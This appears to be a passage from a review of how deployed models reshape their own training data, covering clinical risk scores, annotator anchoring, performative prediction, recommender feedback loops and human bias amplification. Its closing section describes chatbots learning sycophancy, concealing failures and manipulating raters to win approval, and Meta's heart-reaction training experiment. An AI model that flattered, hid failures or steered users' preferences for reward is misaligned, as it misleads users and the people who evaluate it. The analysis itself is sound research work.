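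In the first two scenarios, they set each model to flag 90% of the patients who died, then measured its *specificity*, the share of survivors it did not flag. If specificity falls from 80% to 70%, for example, false alarms rise from 200 to 300 per 1,000 survivors.

- When they retrained a model that predicted death once after use, its specificity fell by 9% to 39%.
- When they trained such a model after a kidney-injury model was already in use, its specificity was 8% to 15% lower.
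- When both models were in use together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

The last two results show that acting on one model's predictions can spoil the labels used to train another. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* gives the example of sepsis, which can lead to death. A model that helps doctors prevent sepsis also prevents some deaths, which changes the records used to train a later mortality model. Even a hospital that carefully tracks its mortality model could miss the cause of this change.

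The ranges are wide because the results depend on assumptions about how clinicians behave and how well treatment works, and hospitals rarely know either in advance. Vaid and colleagues tested only models that make yes-or-no predictions from tables of patient data. Their results are good evidence that the damage can be large, but they don't show how large it is in any working hospital.

There is much less evidence from real deployments. The clearest case is SPARRA, a score that Scotland's health service uses to predict emergency hospital admissions over the next 12 months. Version 3 came into use in 2012–13, and family doctors can look up their patients' scores. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes version 4, which was developed using records of about 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018. During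 those years, doctors could already have been giving extra care to patients with high scores. If that care prevented admissions, some dangerous conditions would look safer in the new training data than they were.

The paper proposes showing doctors the higher of the two scores. If version 3 gives a patient 45% and version 4 gives 15%, the doctor sees 45%. This guards against underestimating risk and reduces accuracy only slightly. But it also keeps the old score when the risk has really fallen, perhaps because of a new drug. If this were repeated with every version, a score could never fall below an earlier model's estimate. The paper anticipates the problem but doesn't measure how much version 3 changed admissions. A test model trained on 2014 data kept its accuracy until 2017, but this doesn't show that version 3's influence was small, because version 3 was in use throughout.

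Other cases are harder to interpret. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) cites a sepsis score that increasingly overestimated risk during the COVID-19 pandemic. Successful prevention would produce that pattern, but so would a change in the patients arriving at hospital. *Development and validation of a machine learning model* (2023) reports that a sepsis model used in five hospitals was about as accurate over three weeks as it had been before deployment. It identified 91% of the 98 sepsis cases among 1,896 patients. Accuracy could have stayed the same even if the alerts led to earlier treatment that saved lives, because the label was a sepsis diagnosis, and earlier treatment may not have changed who received one.

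A poor result can be ambiguous too. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) reports that the widely used Epic Sepsis Model missed two thirds of patients with sepsis in a test at a large academic centre. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that results like this could partly reflect successful treatment. Suppose 100 patients were heading for sepsis, the model flagged 60, and doctors prevented sepsis in 40 of those. The model would have missed 40 of the 60 patients who still developed sepsis, or two thirds. But the alerts would have had to prevent sepsis in two thirds of the flagged patients, so an inaccurate model seems the more likely explanation.

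### When the labeller has seen the answer

Mertens describes two ways a prediction can come true. In the example, a patient whose stomach bulges painfully into the chest is told that a sugar pill will help, and then feels better. In one version, a new examination finds that the bulge has gone. In the other, the bulge is still there, but the patient no longer experiences the symptoms as a problem. The prediction changed the physical condition only in the first version, but the patient would report in both that the pill had worked.

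A model's answer can alter a label whenever people see the answer before judging the case. *Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, especially if it is plausible. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured its effect on annotation with 410 online workers and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, workers read 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York and chose which of 20 themes applied. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

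Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw themes chosen by GPT-4, either as a plain list, as a list described as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form. The workers' majority labels included 40% of GPT-4's themes when they saw no suggestions and 81–87% when they did, depending on how the suggestions appeared. All five workers agreed with GPT-4 on 8% of its themes when they saw no suggestions, compared with 38% when the form highlighted the themes in advance.

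This made the model look much better. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels against the workers' labels using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong and missing labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who hadn't seen its suggestions and 0.79 against labels from people who had. Meta's Llama also rose, from 0.44 to 0.79. The models' answers were the same in both comparisons, so the improvement came entirely from the change in the workers' labels.

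The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the conversations. Workers without suggestions found four excerpts in which people based their vaccination decisions on data. Those who saw GPT-4's list found 19, enough to make reliance on data one of the more common personal motives.

The suggestions may have helped workers notice themes they would otherwise have missed. The experiment can't rule this out, because the task was subjective and had no independent answer key. But these labels can't independently test the model that suggested them, and agreement among workers who all saw the same list isn't good evidence of reliability. If an operator trains the next version on these labels, many of the human judgements it learns from will be the previous version's answers.

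Schroeder and colleagues note that crowdworkers may be unusually easy to influence, and that specialists or people who know the community might resist more. But *From Algorithm to Bedside* warns that doctors can be influenced too, through automation bias, in which they defer to an algorithm even though their own judgement would have been right. This warning comes from a guide for clinicians, not an experiment, so it doesn't show how often a score changes a doctor's reading or the diagnosis in the record.

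In a hospital, anchoring can conceal the effect of successful treatment. Suppose a sepsis alert leads doctors to prevent 20 cases, but also to diagnose sepsis in 20 patients with doubtful symptoms whom they would not otherwise have diagnosed. The total number of recorded cases stays the same, and the model may appear as accurate as before. But the labels are misleading, because they leave out patients whose sepsis was prevented and include others who may not have had it.

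### Holdout groups and their size

The most direct remedy is a *holdout group*, a random sample of patients for whom the hospital calculates no score. Doctors treat them as they would without the model, and the operator trains the next version only on their outcomes. In the first example, 40% of the holdout patients would still have emergencies, so the retrained score would stay at 40% and the alerts would continue for everyone else. If doctors already treat some of these patients on their own judgement, their outcomes measure the risk under ordinary care, not without any treatment.

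People in the group lose whatever benefit the score would have brought them. If the group is too small, however, the next model will be inaccurate for everybody else. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues express the trade-off as

total cost = *k*₁ × *n* + *k*₂(*n*) × (*N* − *n*),

where *N* is the total number of patients, *n* is the size of the holdout group, *k*₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and *k*₂(*n*) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on *n* people.

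Suppose there are 100,000 patients, and 30 in every 1,000 patients without a score have an emergency. For patients with a score, the rate falls to 26 if the model was trained on 1,000 people, 22 if it was trained on 5,000, and 21 if it was trained on 20,000. The people in the training group go without a score, so the total number of emergencies is 2,604, 2,240 or 2,280, respectively. Training on 5,000 is best because training on 20,000 prevents only one more emergency per 1,000 scored patients, while leaving 15,000 more people without a score.

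Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied the formula to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. They assumed 400,000 pregnancies over five years and used artificial data resembling the original records. One method gave an optimal group of 10,271 women and another gave 13,313, or about 3% of the total. The expected numbers of pre-eclampsia cases were almost the same, at 8,172 and 8,164. They generally advise choosing a group that is slightly too large, because costs can rise much faster when the group is too small.

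If the model's average squared error falls in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the size of the holdout group, the best group size grows with the square root of the population. A health service with 100 times as many patients then needs a holdout group only ten times as large. This makes holdout groups much easier to justify for a score used nationally than for one used in a small hospital.

Withholding a useful score from patients is ethically uncomfortable. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that a holdout group limits the harm to a few people, whereas the alternatives make the score less accurate for the whole population. They prove that, under their assumptions, the harm from using a holdout group grows more slowly than the population, while the harm from never updating the score or from retraining it on everyone grows at least in proportion to the population. The argument is persuasive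 when risks change over time and ordinary care is reasonably good. The researchers accept that it fails where leaving even one patient without a score would be unacceptable.

Patients whom doctors chose not to treat were probably at lower risk to begin with than others with the same score, like the defendants whom judges release. This makes them a poor substitute for a holdout group, even though scoring everyone might seem kinder. A holdout group can also be compromised if doctors learn which patients the model tends to flag and apply that knowledge to patients without scores. A hospital can reduce this problem by assigning whole clinics or groups of doctors to work with or without scores, though patients may then differ between clinics.

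*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) describes how to measure an alert's effect without withholding any scores. If the threshold is 20%, patients with scores of 19% and 21% are very similar, but only the second group triggers an alert. Comparing their outcomes can show the alert's effect. The paper extends this method to models that hospitals update while using them, provided the updates are rare or gradual. The method measures the effect of assigning treatment by score, whether or not doctors follow through, and gives little direct information about patients far from the threshold.

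### Predicting outcomes under a stated treatment

A second approach replaces the single risk with a *prediction under intervention*, which is the expected outcome under a particular treatment. In the first example, the predicted risk would be 40% without treatment and 10% with it. More alerts would not make the 40% figure wrong, because they don't change what would happen to an untreated patient. Doctors could also see which patients stand to gain most from treatment, which in the radiotherapy example were those with fast-growing tumours.

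To make such predictions, the operator needs outcomes for similar patients who did and did not receive the treatment. If doctors treat everyone with a score above 20%, new records contain no untreated patients with such scores, just as a recommender's log has no responses to items it never showed. Balcarcel et al. and van Amsterdam et al. consider randomised trials the best source. Ordinary records can mislead analysts because they may omit information that influenced treatment, as records of bail decisions can. If doctors give a drug mainly to patients who look ill, and the records don't mention how the patients looked, the drug may appear to cause deaths that were due to the illness.

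Another option is to fix the response in advance, for example by stopping a certain drug whenever the score exceeds 50%. Liley and colleagues point out in their 2021 paper that the operator would then know how the score had changed each patient's treatment and could account for it. But doctors would lose the freedom to treat an unusual patient differently, and the software may face stricter regulation.

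### Recording actions and hiding answers

All of these analyses are easier if the hospital records which patients a model affected. Mount Sinai recommends that health systems track these patients, and Vaid and colleagues conclude that recording model use may be necessary to keep prediction viable. A useful record would include the score, the model version, whether a doctor saw the alert and what treatment followed. In the first example, the operator could see from the record that the 10% rate came from treated patients and would know not to use it as an estimate of untreated risk.

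However, records alone can't supply the missing outcomes or show how much a score influenced a doctor who might have given the same treatment without it. If the operator discards the data of every patient whose treatment followed an alert, the remaining data will contain too few high-risk patients. Keeping records mainly requires extra software and paperwork, a modest burden compared with running a trial, but the benefit depends on having a suitable comparison group.

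Operators can counter anchoring by collecting at least some judgements before people see the model's answer. This may take less time than they expect. In Schroeder and colleagues' main experiment, workers took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them. An extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful may account for part of the difference, but there was no sign that suggestions saved time. An operator could therefore collect a random sample of independent labels for testing, even if annotators see suggestions for the rest. The researchers also propose showing several possible answers or the model's confidence, which might weaken anchoring, but they did not test either.

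Doctors could similarly write down a provisional diagnosis before seeing the score. In an emergency the delay might be dangerous, so the hospital may prefer that another doctor review the case later with the score hidden. This review takes specialist time and removes only the score's influence on the reviewer. If the alert led to treatment that prevented the emergency, even an independent reviewer will correctly record that no emergency occurred.

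## How a deployed model changes the people and data it learns from

A hospital score changes outcomes by prompting treatment. A deployed model can also change which cases appear in the data, how people behave and perhaps what they like or believe. If a video service predicts a long watch time for a film, it displays the film prominently, more people watch it, and the next model learns from the increased viewing. A traffic forecast can instead prove wrong because drivers respond to it by crowding onto the road it showed as clear.

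Economists argued about this long before machine learning. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), begins with Oskar Morgenstern, who claimed in 1928 that an influential economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that at least one forecast will still come true, provided the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. The hospital alerts did not meet this condition because their 20% threshold was sharp.

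### Two meanings of a good model

The modern theory comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that gave the survey its title. They write θ for a model's weights and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying the model. The change may come from the operator's decisions or from people's reactions, including deliberate attempts to get a better score. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on an example z. The *performative risk* is then

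PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over examples z from D(θ).

In ordinary machine learning the data don't depend on θ. Here the weights determine both the predictions and the data that test them, so a model can be good in two senses:

- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that this model produces. Retraining on those data returns the same model.
- A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk of all, with each candidate judged on the data it would itself produce.

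An operator can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on current data. If retraining doesn't improve the model, it is stable. Checking whether the model is optimal is harder, because current data don't show how people would respond to a different one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it receives never contradict it.

### When retraining settles down

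Suppose the video service predicts the average minutes people will watch a film, and the true average is 10 + 0.5 × the current prediction. The first model predicts 0, so people watch for 10 minutes and the retrained model predicts 10. The higher prediction gives the film a better position, the average rises to 15, and the next model predicts 15. Each round halves the gap between the prediction and 20, where the prediction equals the true average. Changing the coefficient of 0.5 can give very different results.

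| Coefficient | Successive predictions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | They approach 20 |
| −0.5 | 0, 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | They approach 6.67 from alternating sides |
| 1 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | They rise by 10 every time |
| 1.2 | 0, 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 | They rise by more every time |

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, whatever the starting point, if

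ε < γ / β.

- ε is the *sensitivity* of the data to the model. It limits how far the data can move for each unit of change in the weights. In the example, raising the prediction by one minute lengthens viewing by half a minute, so ε is 0.5.
- γ is the *strong convexity* of the loss, meaning its minimum curvature. When γ is large, the loss rises steeply on both sides of the best model, so a small change in the data can't move the best model far.
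- β is the *smoothness* of the loss. It limits how much the slope of the loss can change when an example or the weights change.

The proof compares two models before and after one round of retraining. If their weights are a distance *d* apart, their data differ by at most ε*d*, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βε*d*. If the loss has curvature γ, the retrained models are at most βε*d*/γ apart. When εβ/γ is below 1, every round brings them closer. For the squared error (*y* − θ)², both γ and β equal 2, so the limit on ε is 1, which matches the table.

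Retraining can fail if any part of the condition is missing. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' counterexamples, θ lies between −1 and 1, the loss is *y* × θ, and the outcome *y* is ε × θ. If θ starts slightly above zero, *y* is positive, so the loss is lowest at θ = −1. That makes *y* negative, so the next model is θ = 1, and retraining alternates between the two forever, however small ε is. Because the loss has no curvature, even a tiny change in the data can move the best model from one end of the range to the other.

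The condition is hard to verify for a large neural network, because its loss is generally not strongly convex in the weights. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe later work that relaxes this requirement by measuring sensitivity to changes in predictions instead of weights. The operator would still have to find out how strongly people respond.

### A stable model that isn't the best

In the watch-time example, the stable prediction of 20 is also optimal if the spread of watch times stays the same. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the two can differ. The same mathematics applies to two equally large groups of viewers, football fans (*X* = 1) and everyone else (*X* = −1). The chance that a viewer clicks on a match is

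1/2 + μ*X* + εθ*X*,

where μ is the groups' own difference in taste and ε is the influence of the model. The model predicts 1/2 + θ*X*, and its loss is the squared error. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), while the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.12 and ε = 0.25, these values are 0.16 and 0.24.

| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance that a fan clicks | 66% | 74% |
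| Actual chance that a fan clicks | 66% | 68% |
| Average squared error | 0.2244 | 0.2212 |

The optimal model exaggerates the fans' interest but has a lower error than the stable model. The exaggeration makes fans more likely to click and other viewers less likely, and click rates closer to 0% or 100% are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, fitting current data better, from *steering*, moving people towards behaviour that gives a lower loss. On the stable model's data, the optimal model would do worse than the stable model, with an error of 0.2308. The change in viewers' behaviour then lowers the error by 0.0096, which more than makes up for the poorer fit.

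"Optimal" here refers only to prediction error. Nothing in the example suggests that viewers are better off when a service exaggerates the difference between them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however predictions influence the data, but shows that these accurate predictions are often undesirable.

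When a model has little influence, the stable and optimal models are close. Perdomo and colleagues show that they are at most 2*L*ε/γ apart, where *L* limits how quickly the loss changes with the data. The operator of such a model can therefore retrain until it settles and expect a nearly optimal result, in this narrow sense.

### When the model's influence is strong

With a coefficient of 1.2, predictions in the watch-time example grow without limit. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that a penalty on large predictions can stop this. If δ is the size of the penalty, the update becomes

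new prediction = (10 + 1.2 × old prediction) / (1 + δ).

With δ = 0.5, the predictions are 0, 6.7, 12, 16.3 and so on, eventually settling at 33.3. Engineers usually add such penalties to help a model generalise to new examples, but here the penalty controls the feedback loop.

The settled prediction is too low, since people now watch for 50 minutes, but it can still rank films correctly. Hardt calls the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, here 10 minutes, the *stable signal*. A film with a stable signal of 20 would settle at 66.7, twice as high, so the better film would still rank higher. This depends on the model influencing every film equally. By Hardt's formula for unequal influence, a film with a signal of 15 and a coefficient of 0.9 would settle at 25, below the film with a signal of only 10, so the penalised loop would favour the film that gains more from promotion.

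Hardt also gives a shortcut for finding the stable value without further retraining. Without a penalty, the first three predictions in the original example are 0, 10 and 15. The second change is half the first, so the coefficient must be 0.5, and the operator can calculate that the stable value is 20. This works only if the film's appeal and the model's influence stay constant between rounds.

Real retraining is never exact, because each round uses a limited sample. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026), which studies several models that influence one another's data, bounds the resulting error. If each round shrinks the distance from equilibrium to α times its previous value, and each retraining misses its target by at most η, the models end up within η/(1 − α) of equilibrium. If η is one minute, this bound is two minutes when α is 0.5 but ten minutes when α is 0.9. Strong influence therefore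 makes a loop less precise well before it makes it unstable. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) adds that the quantity that governs convergence also determines whether a model can give valid uncertainty ranges for its predictions.

Sometimes no single stable model exists. In an example from the 2020 paper, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most one half and 0 if it is higher. Retraining on the latest data makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1, much like the clinical scores that switched alerts on and off. Even when a stable model exists, computer scientists know of no efficient general method for finding it when predictions strongly influence outcomes.

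In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid both difficulties by letting the operator choose at random among the models produced so far. Their result uses *regret*, the difference between the total loss of a sequence of models and that of the best fixed model in hindsight. If a training method's regret over *T* rounds grows more slowly than *T*, the random mixture of its models becomes stable. They prove this without assuming anything about how people respond.

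Suppose the operator in the last example retrains on all the data collected so far. Starting from 0, the predictions are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, approaching one half, while the outcomes keep alternating. No fixed prediction would have done noticeably better on these data, so the mixture is nearly stable. But predicting one half is of little use when every outcome is 0 or 1. Farina and Perdomo's theorem helps explain why ordinary training methods often don't run out of control, but a method can stay under control and still predict poorly.

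### Simulations of narrowing tastes

A recommender's influence could narrow people's choices, or make different people's choices more alike. Much of the early evidence comes from simulations. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users who each chose one item at a time, guided by the item's position in a list and by their own preferences, which never changed. The study compared four common kinds of recommender with random recommendations and with an ideal system given every user's preferences.

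The similarity between two users is the number of items both chose divided by the number either chose. Two people with ten items each and five in common would score 5/15, or 0.33. When a recommender trained only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike, then returned to the level under an ideal system. When it retrained at every step, their choices became more alike than under the ideal system, and users gained nothing from the extra similarity. Users who got less value from the recommendations tended to have been pushed closer to the users most like them.

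*Simulation as Experiment* (2021) found that this result depends on how one pairs the users. Chaney and colleagues paired people whom the recommender currently rated as similar, and these pairs changed with every retraining. When people were paired by their true preferences instead, the results were very different, and not every recommender made behaviour more uniform than the ideal system did. In the original paper, however, randomly paired users also became more alike under every recommender except the random one. The loop in this simulation therefore does seem to make the whole population more uniform, but its effect on people with similar tastes is less certain.

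*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) allows users' preferences to change. It uses "filter bubble" for a system's limited selection of items and "echo chamber" for the effect of repeated exposure on a user's interest. In its simulation, a recommender shows five items at a time, and the user's interest in an item determines the chance of a click. For a typical self-reinforcing item, a click raises interest by a small amount and a failure to click lowers it by the same amount. If that amount is 0.01, a user whose interest starts at 0 has a 50% chance of clicking. The chance rises to 73% when clicks outnumber non-clicks by 100, which brings interest to 1, and to 95% when clicks outnumber non-clicks by 300.

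All the recommenders except one that chose at random soon concentrated on the few items whose appeal grew fastest. A recommender with perfect knowledge of current interests drove those interests to extremes faster than two that had to learn by trial and error. Exploration had a mixed effect because it spreads attention over more items but also helps the system find the most habit-forming ones. Even random recommendations eventually led to extreme interests. Jiang and colleagues' main remedy is to keep adding new items, fast enough that none has to appear repeatedly.

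These extremes follow largely from the assumptions. In the simulation, interest can grow without limit and users never get bored. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) also objects that Jiang and colleagues treat users and items as independent, whereas many recommenders use one person's choices to predict another's. The simulation is useful for comparing recommenders if interests reinforce themselves, but it can't show how often real interests do.

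### Recommenders that learn from their own suggestions

Newer recommenders often include large language models, which may describe users, generate extra training data or choose the recommendations. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) tested what happens when such systems learn from their own output. The simulation started with real user records for films, books and local businesses, with the later records divided into five periods. In each period, the system recommended to each active user as many items as that user had actually consumed. The simulation then recorded those recommendations as the user's choices and retrained the system on them.

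The recommender A-LLMRec uses a language model to write its recommendations. After the fifth period, Park and colleagues divided its users into two groups by the system's internal representation of them. The distance between these same users' groups had grown from 3.73 in the first period to 9.29 in the fifth, although the two groups had nearly identical tastes in film genres. A conventional recommender showed a much weaker trend or none.

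The distance needs cautious interpretation because groups chosen for being far apart at the end will tend to have been closer earlier. The conventional recommender went through the same procedure, so this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The distance also only measures how the system represents users, and no real person's taste changed in the experiment.

In each period, for 86–92% of users, the past item to which the language model gave the most attention was one of its own earlier recommendations, which the simulation had inserted into the user's history. The share fell to 45–65% when half of the new records were real choices. Over the five periods, A-LLMRec's ability to find films that users actually went on to watch fell by up to 6.19% when it learned only from its own recommendations, but rose by 23.74% when half of the new records were real choices.

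Errors also persisted over time. Another system used a language model to guess users' occupations, and about 93% of its guesses didn't match the film records, both in the first period and in later ones. It described many users as film critics, an occupation that doesn't appear in the data. Park and colleagues call the setting with no human choices a stress test, not a realistic deployment. The practical lesson from the test is that a recommender needs a steady supply of choices it didn't make itself.

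### What field studies found

Field evidence on narrowing is mixed. Jiang and colleagues review several studies of real users. A 2014 study of MovieLens, a film-rating site, found that the films recommended to users became less varied over time, as did the films they rated or watched. A 2016 study of online news found that the use of online services was associated with greater political distance between users, but also with more exposure to the side they liked less. Three studies of online news consumption, from 2016 and 2018, found evidence against echo chambers. Research on Facebook in 2015 found that people's own choices played a larger role than the algorithm.

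These studies measured different things, so they don't necessarily contradict one another. A person's film list can narrow while their political reading stays broad. Even when a list narrows, the recommender may not be the cause, because people may settle into favourites anyway. The studies are a good reason not to treat the simulated extremes as a forecast.

The field evidence that a system can redirect behaviour in the moment is stronger. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a randomised experiment in which a browser extension rearranged people's search results. Consistently moving the top result down the page could cut its traffic by as much as 66%. They use this figure to estimate Google's influence on a shopping-comparison site. They assume that 80% of the site's search traffic comes from Google and that 70% of that arrives while the site is in one of the top two positions. They also multiply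 the 66% by 0.8 because the effect is smaller in second place. On these assumptions, Google could redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%, of the site's search traffic.

The experiment measured clicks and doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed. But the lost clicks would bias a ranking model trained on them without a correction for position.

### A reward for changing preferences

A system that trains for long-term engagement can raise its score by finding what people like or by making them easier to please. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) argues that the training method affects which of these happens. A method that only improves the next prediction may not learn to change users. The incentive to change them can take effect if an outer process selects among whole systems by their later performance. Suppose a company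 runs ten recommenders for three months and copies the one with the most clicks. If that recommender got the most clicks because it happened to make its users fonder of outrage, the company has unintentionally selected for that effect. A/B tests that reward engagement work similarly, although a seven-day test like Meta's leaves less time for preferences to change.

Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested a possible safeguard on simulated users. They penalised a recommender for moving users away from preferences it had not produced, then evaluated its recommendations against three sets of preferences.

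| Preferences used to value the recommendations | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those the recommender had produced | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those users had at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those users would have had after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender scored highest when judged by the preferences it had produced and below zero when judged by the users' original ones. The penalty lowered the score in the first row by nearly a third, but the results were good in all three rows. The pattern was similar when the recommender trained on an estimated model of the users instead of the true one.

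Applying this to real people is harder, because an operator would have to infer from clicks both what users want and how a recommender would change it. The operator would also have to decide which changes are acceptable and which the penalty should discourage, since someone who slowly learns to enjoy opera through good recommendations has also moved away from their original preferences. Comparing users' preferences with what they would have become under random recommendations is a reasonable attempt to allow for natural change, but random recommendations also influence people.

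### People who pick up a model's bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) provides the best direct evidence that a model can change the people it learns from. It reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their 5,000 answers chose it 65% of the time on new faces.

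The amplification came from noise in the labels. When the network trained on correct labels with 3% switched to "sad", its bias was also 3%, but when it trained on random labels with the same small bias, it classified every group as sad. Random labels contain no pattern that links a face to an answer, so the network is right most often if it always predicts the more common answer. User feedback is often noisy and slightly one-sided, so a model trained on it could exaggerate the imbalance in the same way.

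Glickman and Sharot then showed the network's answers to 50 new people. On each trial, participants first gave their own judgement, then saw the network's answer and could change theirs. Before these trials, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. The share of "more sad" answers among their first judgements rose from 50.7% in the opening block of trials to 61.4% in the last. This differs from the anchoring that Schroeder and colleagues measured, because participants had learned the network's bias and applied it to new faces before seeing its answers for them.

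The same procedure with people in place of the network produced no significant change (50.6% before and 51.5% during the interaction). Participants changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the network, compared with 11% of disagreements with a person. Two further groups were misled about the source. Those who saw the network's answers but were told they came from a person moved from 50.5% to 55.3%, and those who saw human answers labelled as AI moved from 49.0% to 54.6%. Both the network's more consistent bias and the belief that it was an AI seem to have contributed to the shift.

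Another experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When asked for pictures of financial managers, it produced white men 85% of the time. Before and after seeing such pictures, 100 participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose white men 32.4% of the time before and 38.2% after. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the rate went from 28.4% to 27.3%. Glickman and Sharot replicated the finding in a follow-up with a slightly different task.

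None of these experiments ran the loop more than once. People's answers trained a network, and the network changed other people's answers, but nobody retrained the network on those new answers to see whether the bias kept growing. The snowball effect Glickman and Sharot describe is a plausible extrapolation from one pass through the loop. They say further research must establish how long the bias lasts. In the original group, who worked without AI, the bias shrank with practice, from 56.7% "more sad" answers in the first block to 51.9% in the later ones.

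People can also become more accurate by working with a model. In one experiment, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right before seeing an algorithm's answer. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points after they worked with an accurate algorithm. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their own average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. In follow-up experiments, groups of 50 people worked with only one of the algorithms for longer, and the effects in both directions were larger. In the main experiment, the two algorithms had equally strong effects, but participants believed the accurate one had influenced them more. An operator who asks users whether a model has biased them may therefore get a falsely reassuring answer.

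## When the model learns to win approval

People often can't tell how much a model has influenced them, yet their ratings may help train its next version. Training on approval makes a model more likely to do whatever earned the approval. A user may give a correct answer a thumbs-up because it is accurate, because its tone is warm, or because it agrees with what they already thought, and the label doesn't record which.

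Suppose a man asks a chatbot to check his plan for a café, and the plan contains a costly mistake. The chatbot could earn a thumbs-up by finding the mistake. It could also earn one through flattery, by praising the plan; through concealment, by not mentioning that it failed to open his spreadsheet; or through influence over the rater, by persuading him that costs matter little at this stage, so that he is happy with a superficial check. All of these can produce the same label as good work. *Sycophancy* is the usual name for a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users too much.

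A chatbot can learn to flatter users without any intention to deceive them, even if most of them value honesty. Suppose 60% of raters give honest criticism a thumbs-up, 70% give praise a thumbs-up, and the rest give a thumbs-down. If a thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as −1, criticism earns 0.2 on average and praise earns 0.4. Training will therefore favour praise, although most raters liked the criticism.

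### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its general chatbot, Meta AI, to earn more hearts. Users can press and hold a message and choose a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. Hearts were most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation on a friendly note.

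Meta preferred hearts to thumbs-up partly because hearts correlated more strongly with continued use. When the share of hearts on a new user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user would still be active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. But someone who already likes the chatbot may both send hearts and come back, so getting more hearts from users wouldn't necessarily make them return.

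The engineers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Each example contained up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, the user's latest message, the reply, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. The engineers added extra examples with hearts to bring their share to 10% of the data. The model scored replies that had received a heart above replies that had not about 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten versions of the chatbot also correlated closely (0.95) with changes in how often users sent hearts in Meta's A/B tests, but none of those versions had been trained directly to win hearts. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since people rarely send a heart after one.

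Meta then trained three copies of a chatbot based on its Llama 3 model. All three weighted a helpfulness reward at 0.7 and a safety reward at 0.3, but they weighted hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. It trained them by rejection sampling, keeping the best of four replies to each prompt. It then randomly assigned users to the three copies, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
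|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 messages | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The heart rate rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and 28% with the larger one. Hearts are so rare that the 28% rise added only about 28 per 100,000 messages (margin of error about 19 to 37), for a total of about 128. But the training changed the chatbot's style for everyone, including people who never send hearts. Its tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. The heart rate rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

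Han and colleagues put the loss of helpfulness at 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero. By the formula for reward models given earlier, a drop of 0.25 points means annotators would prefer the original chatbot's reply about 56% of the time. This loss is modest but noticeable across millions of conversations.

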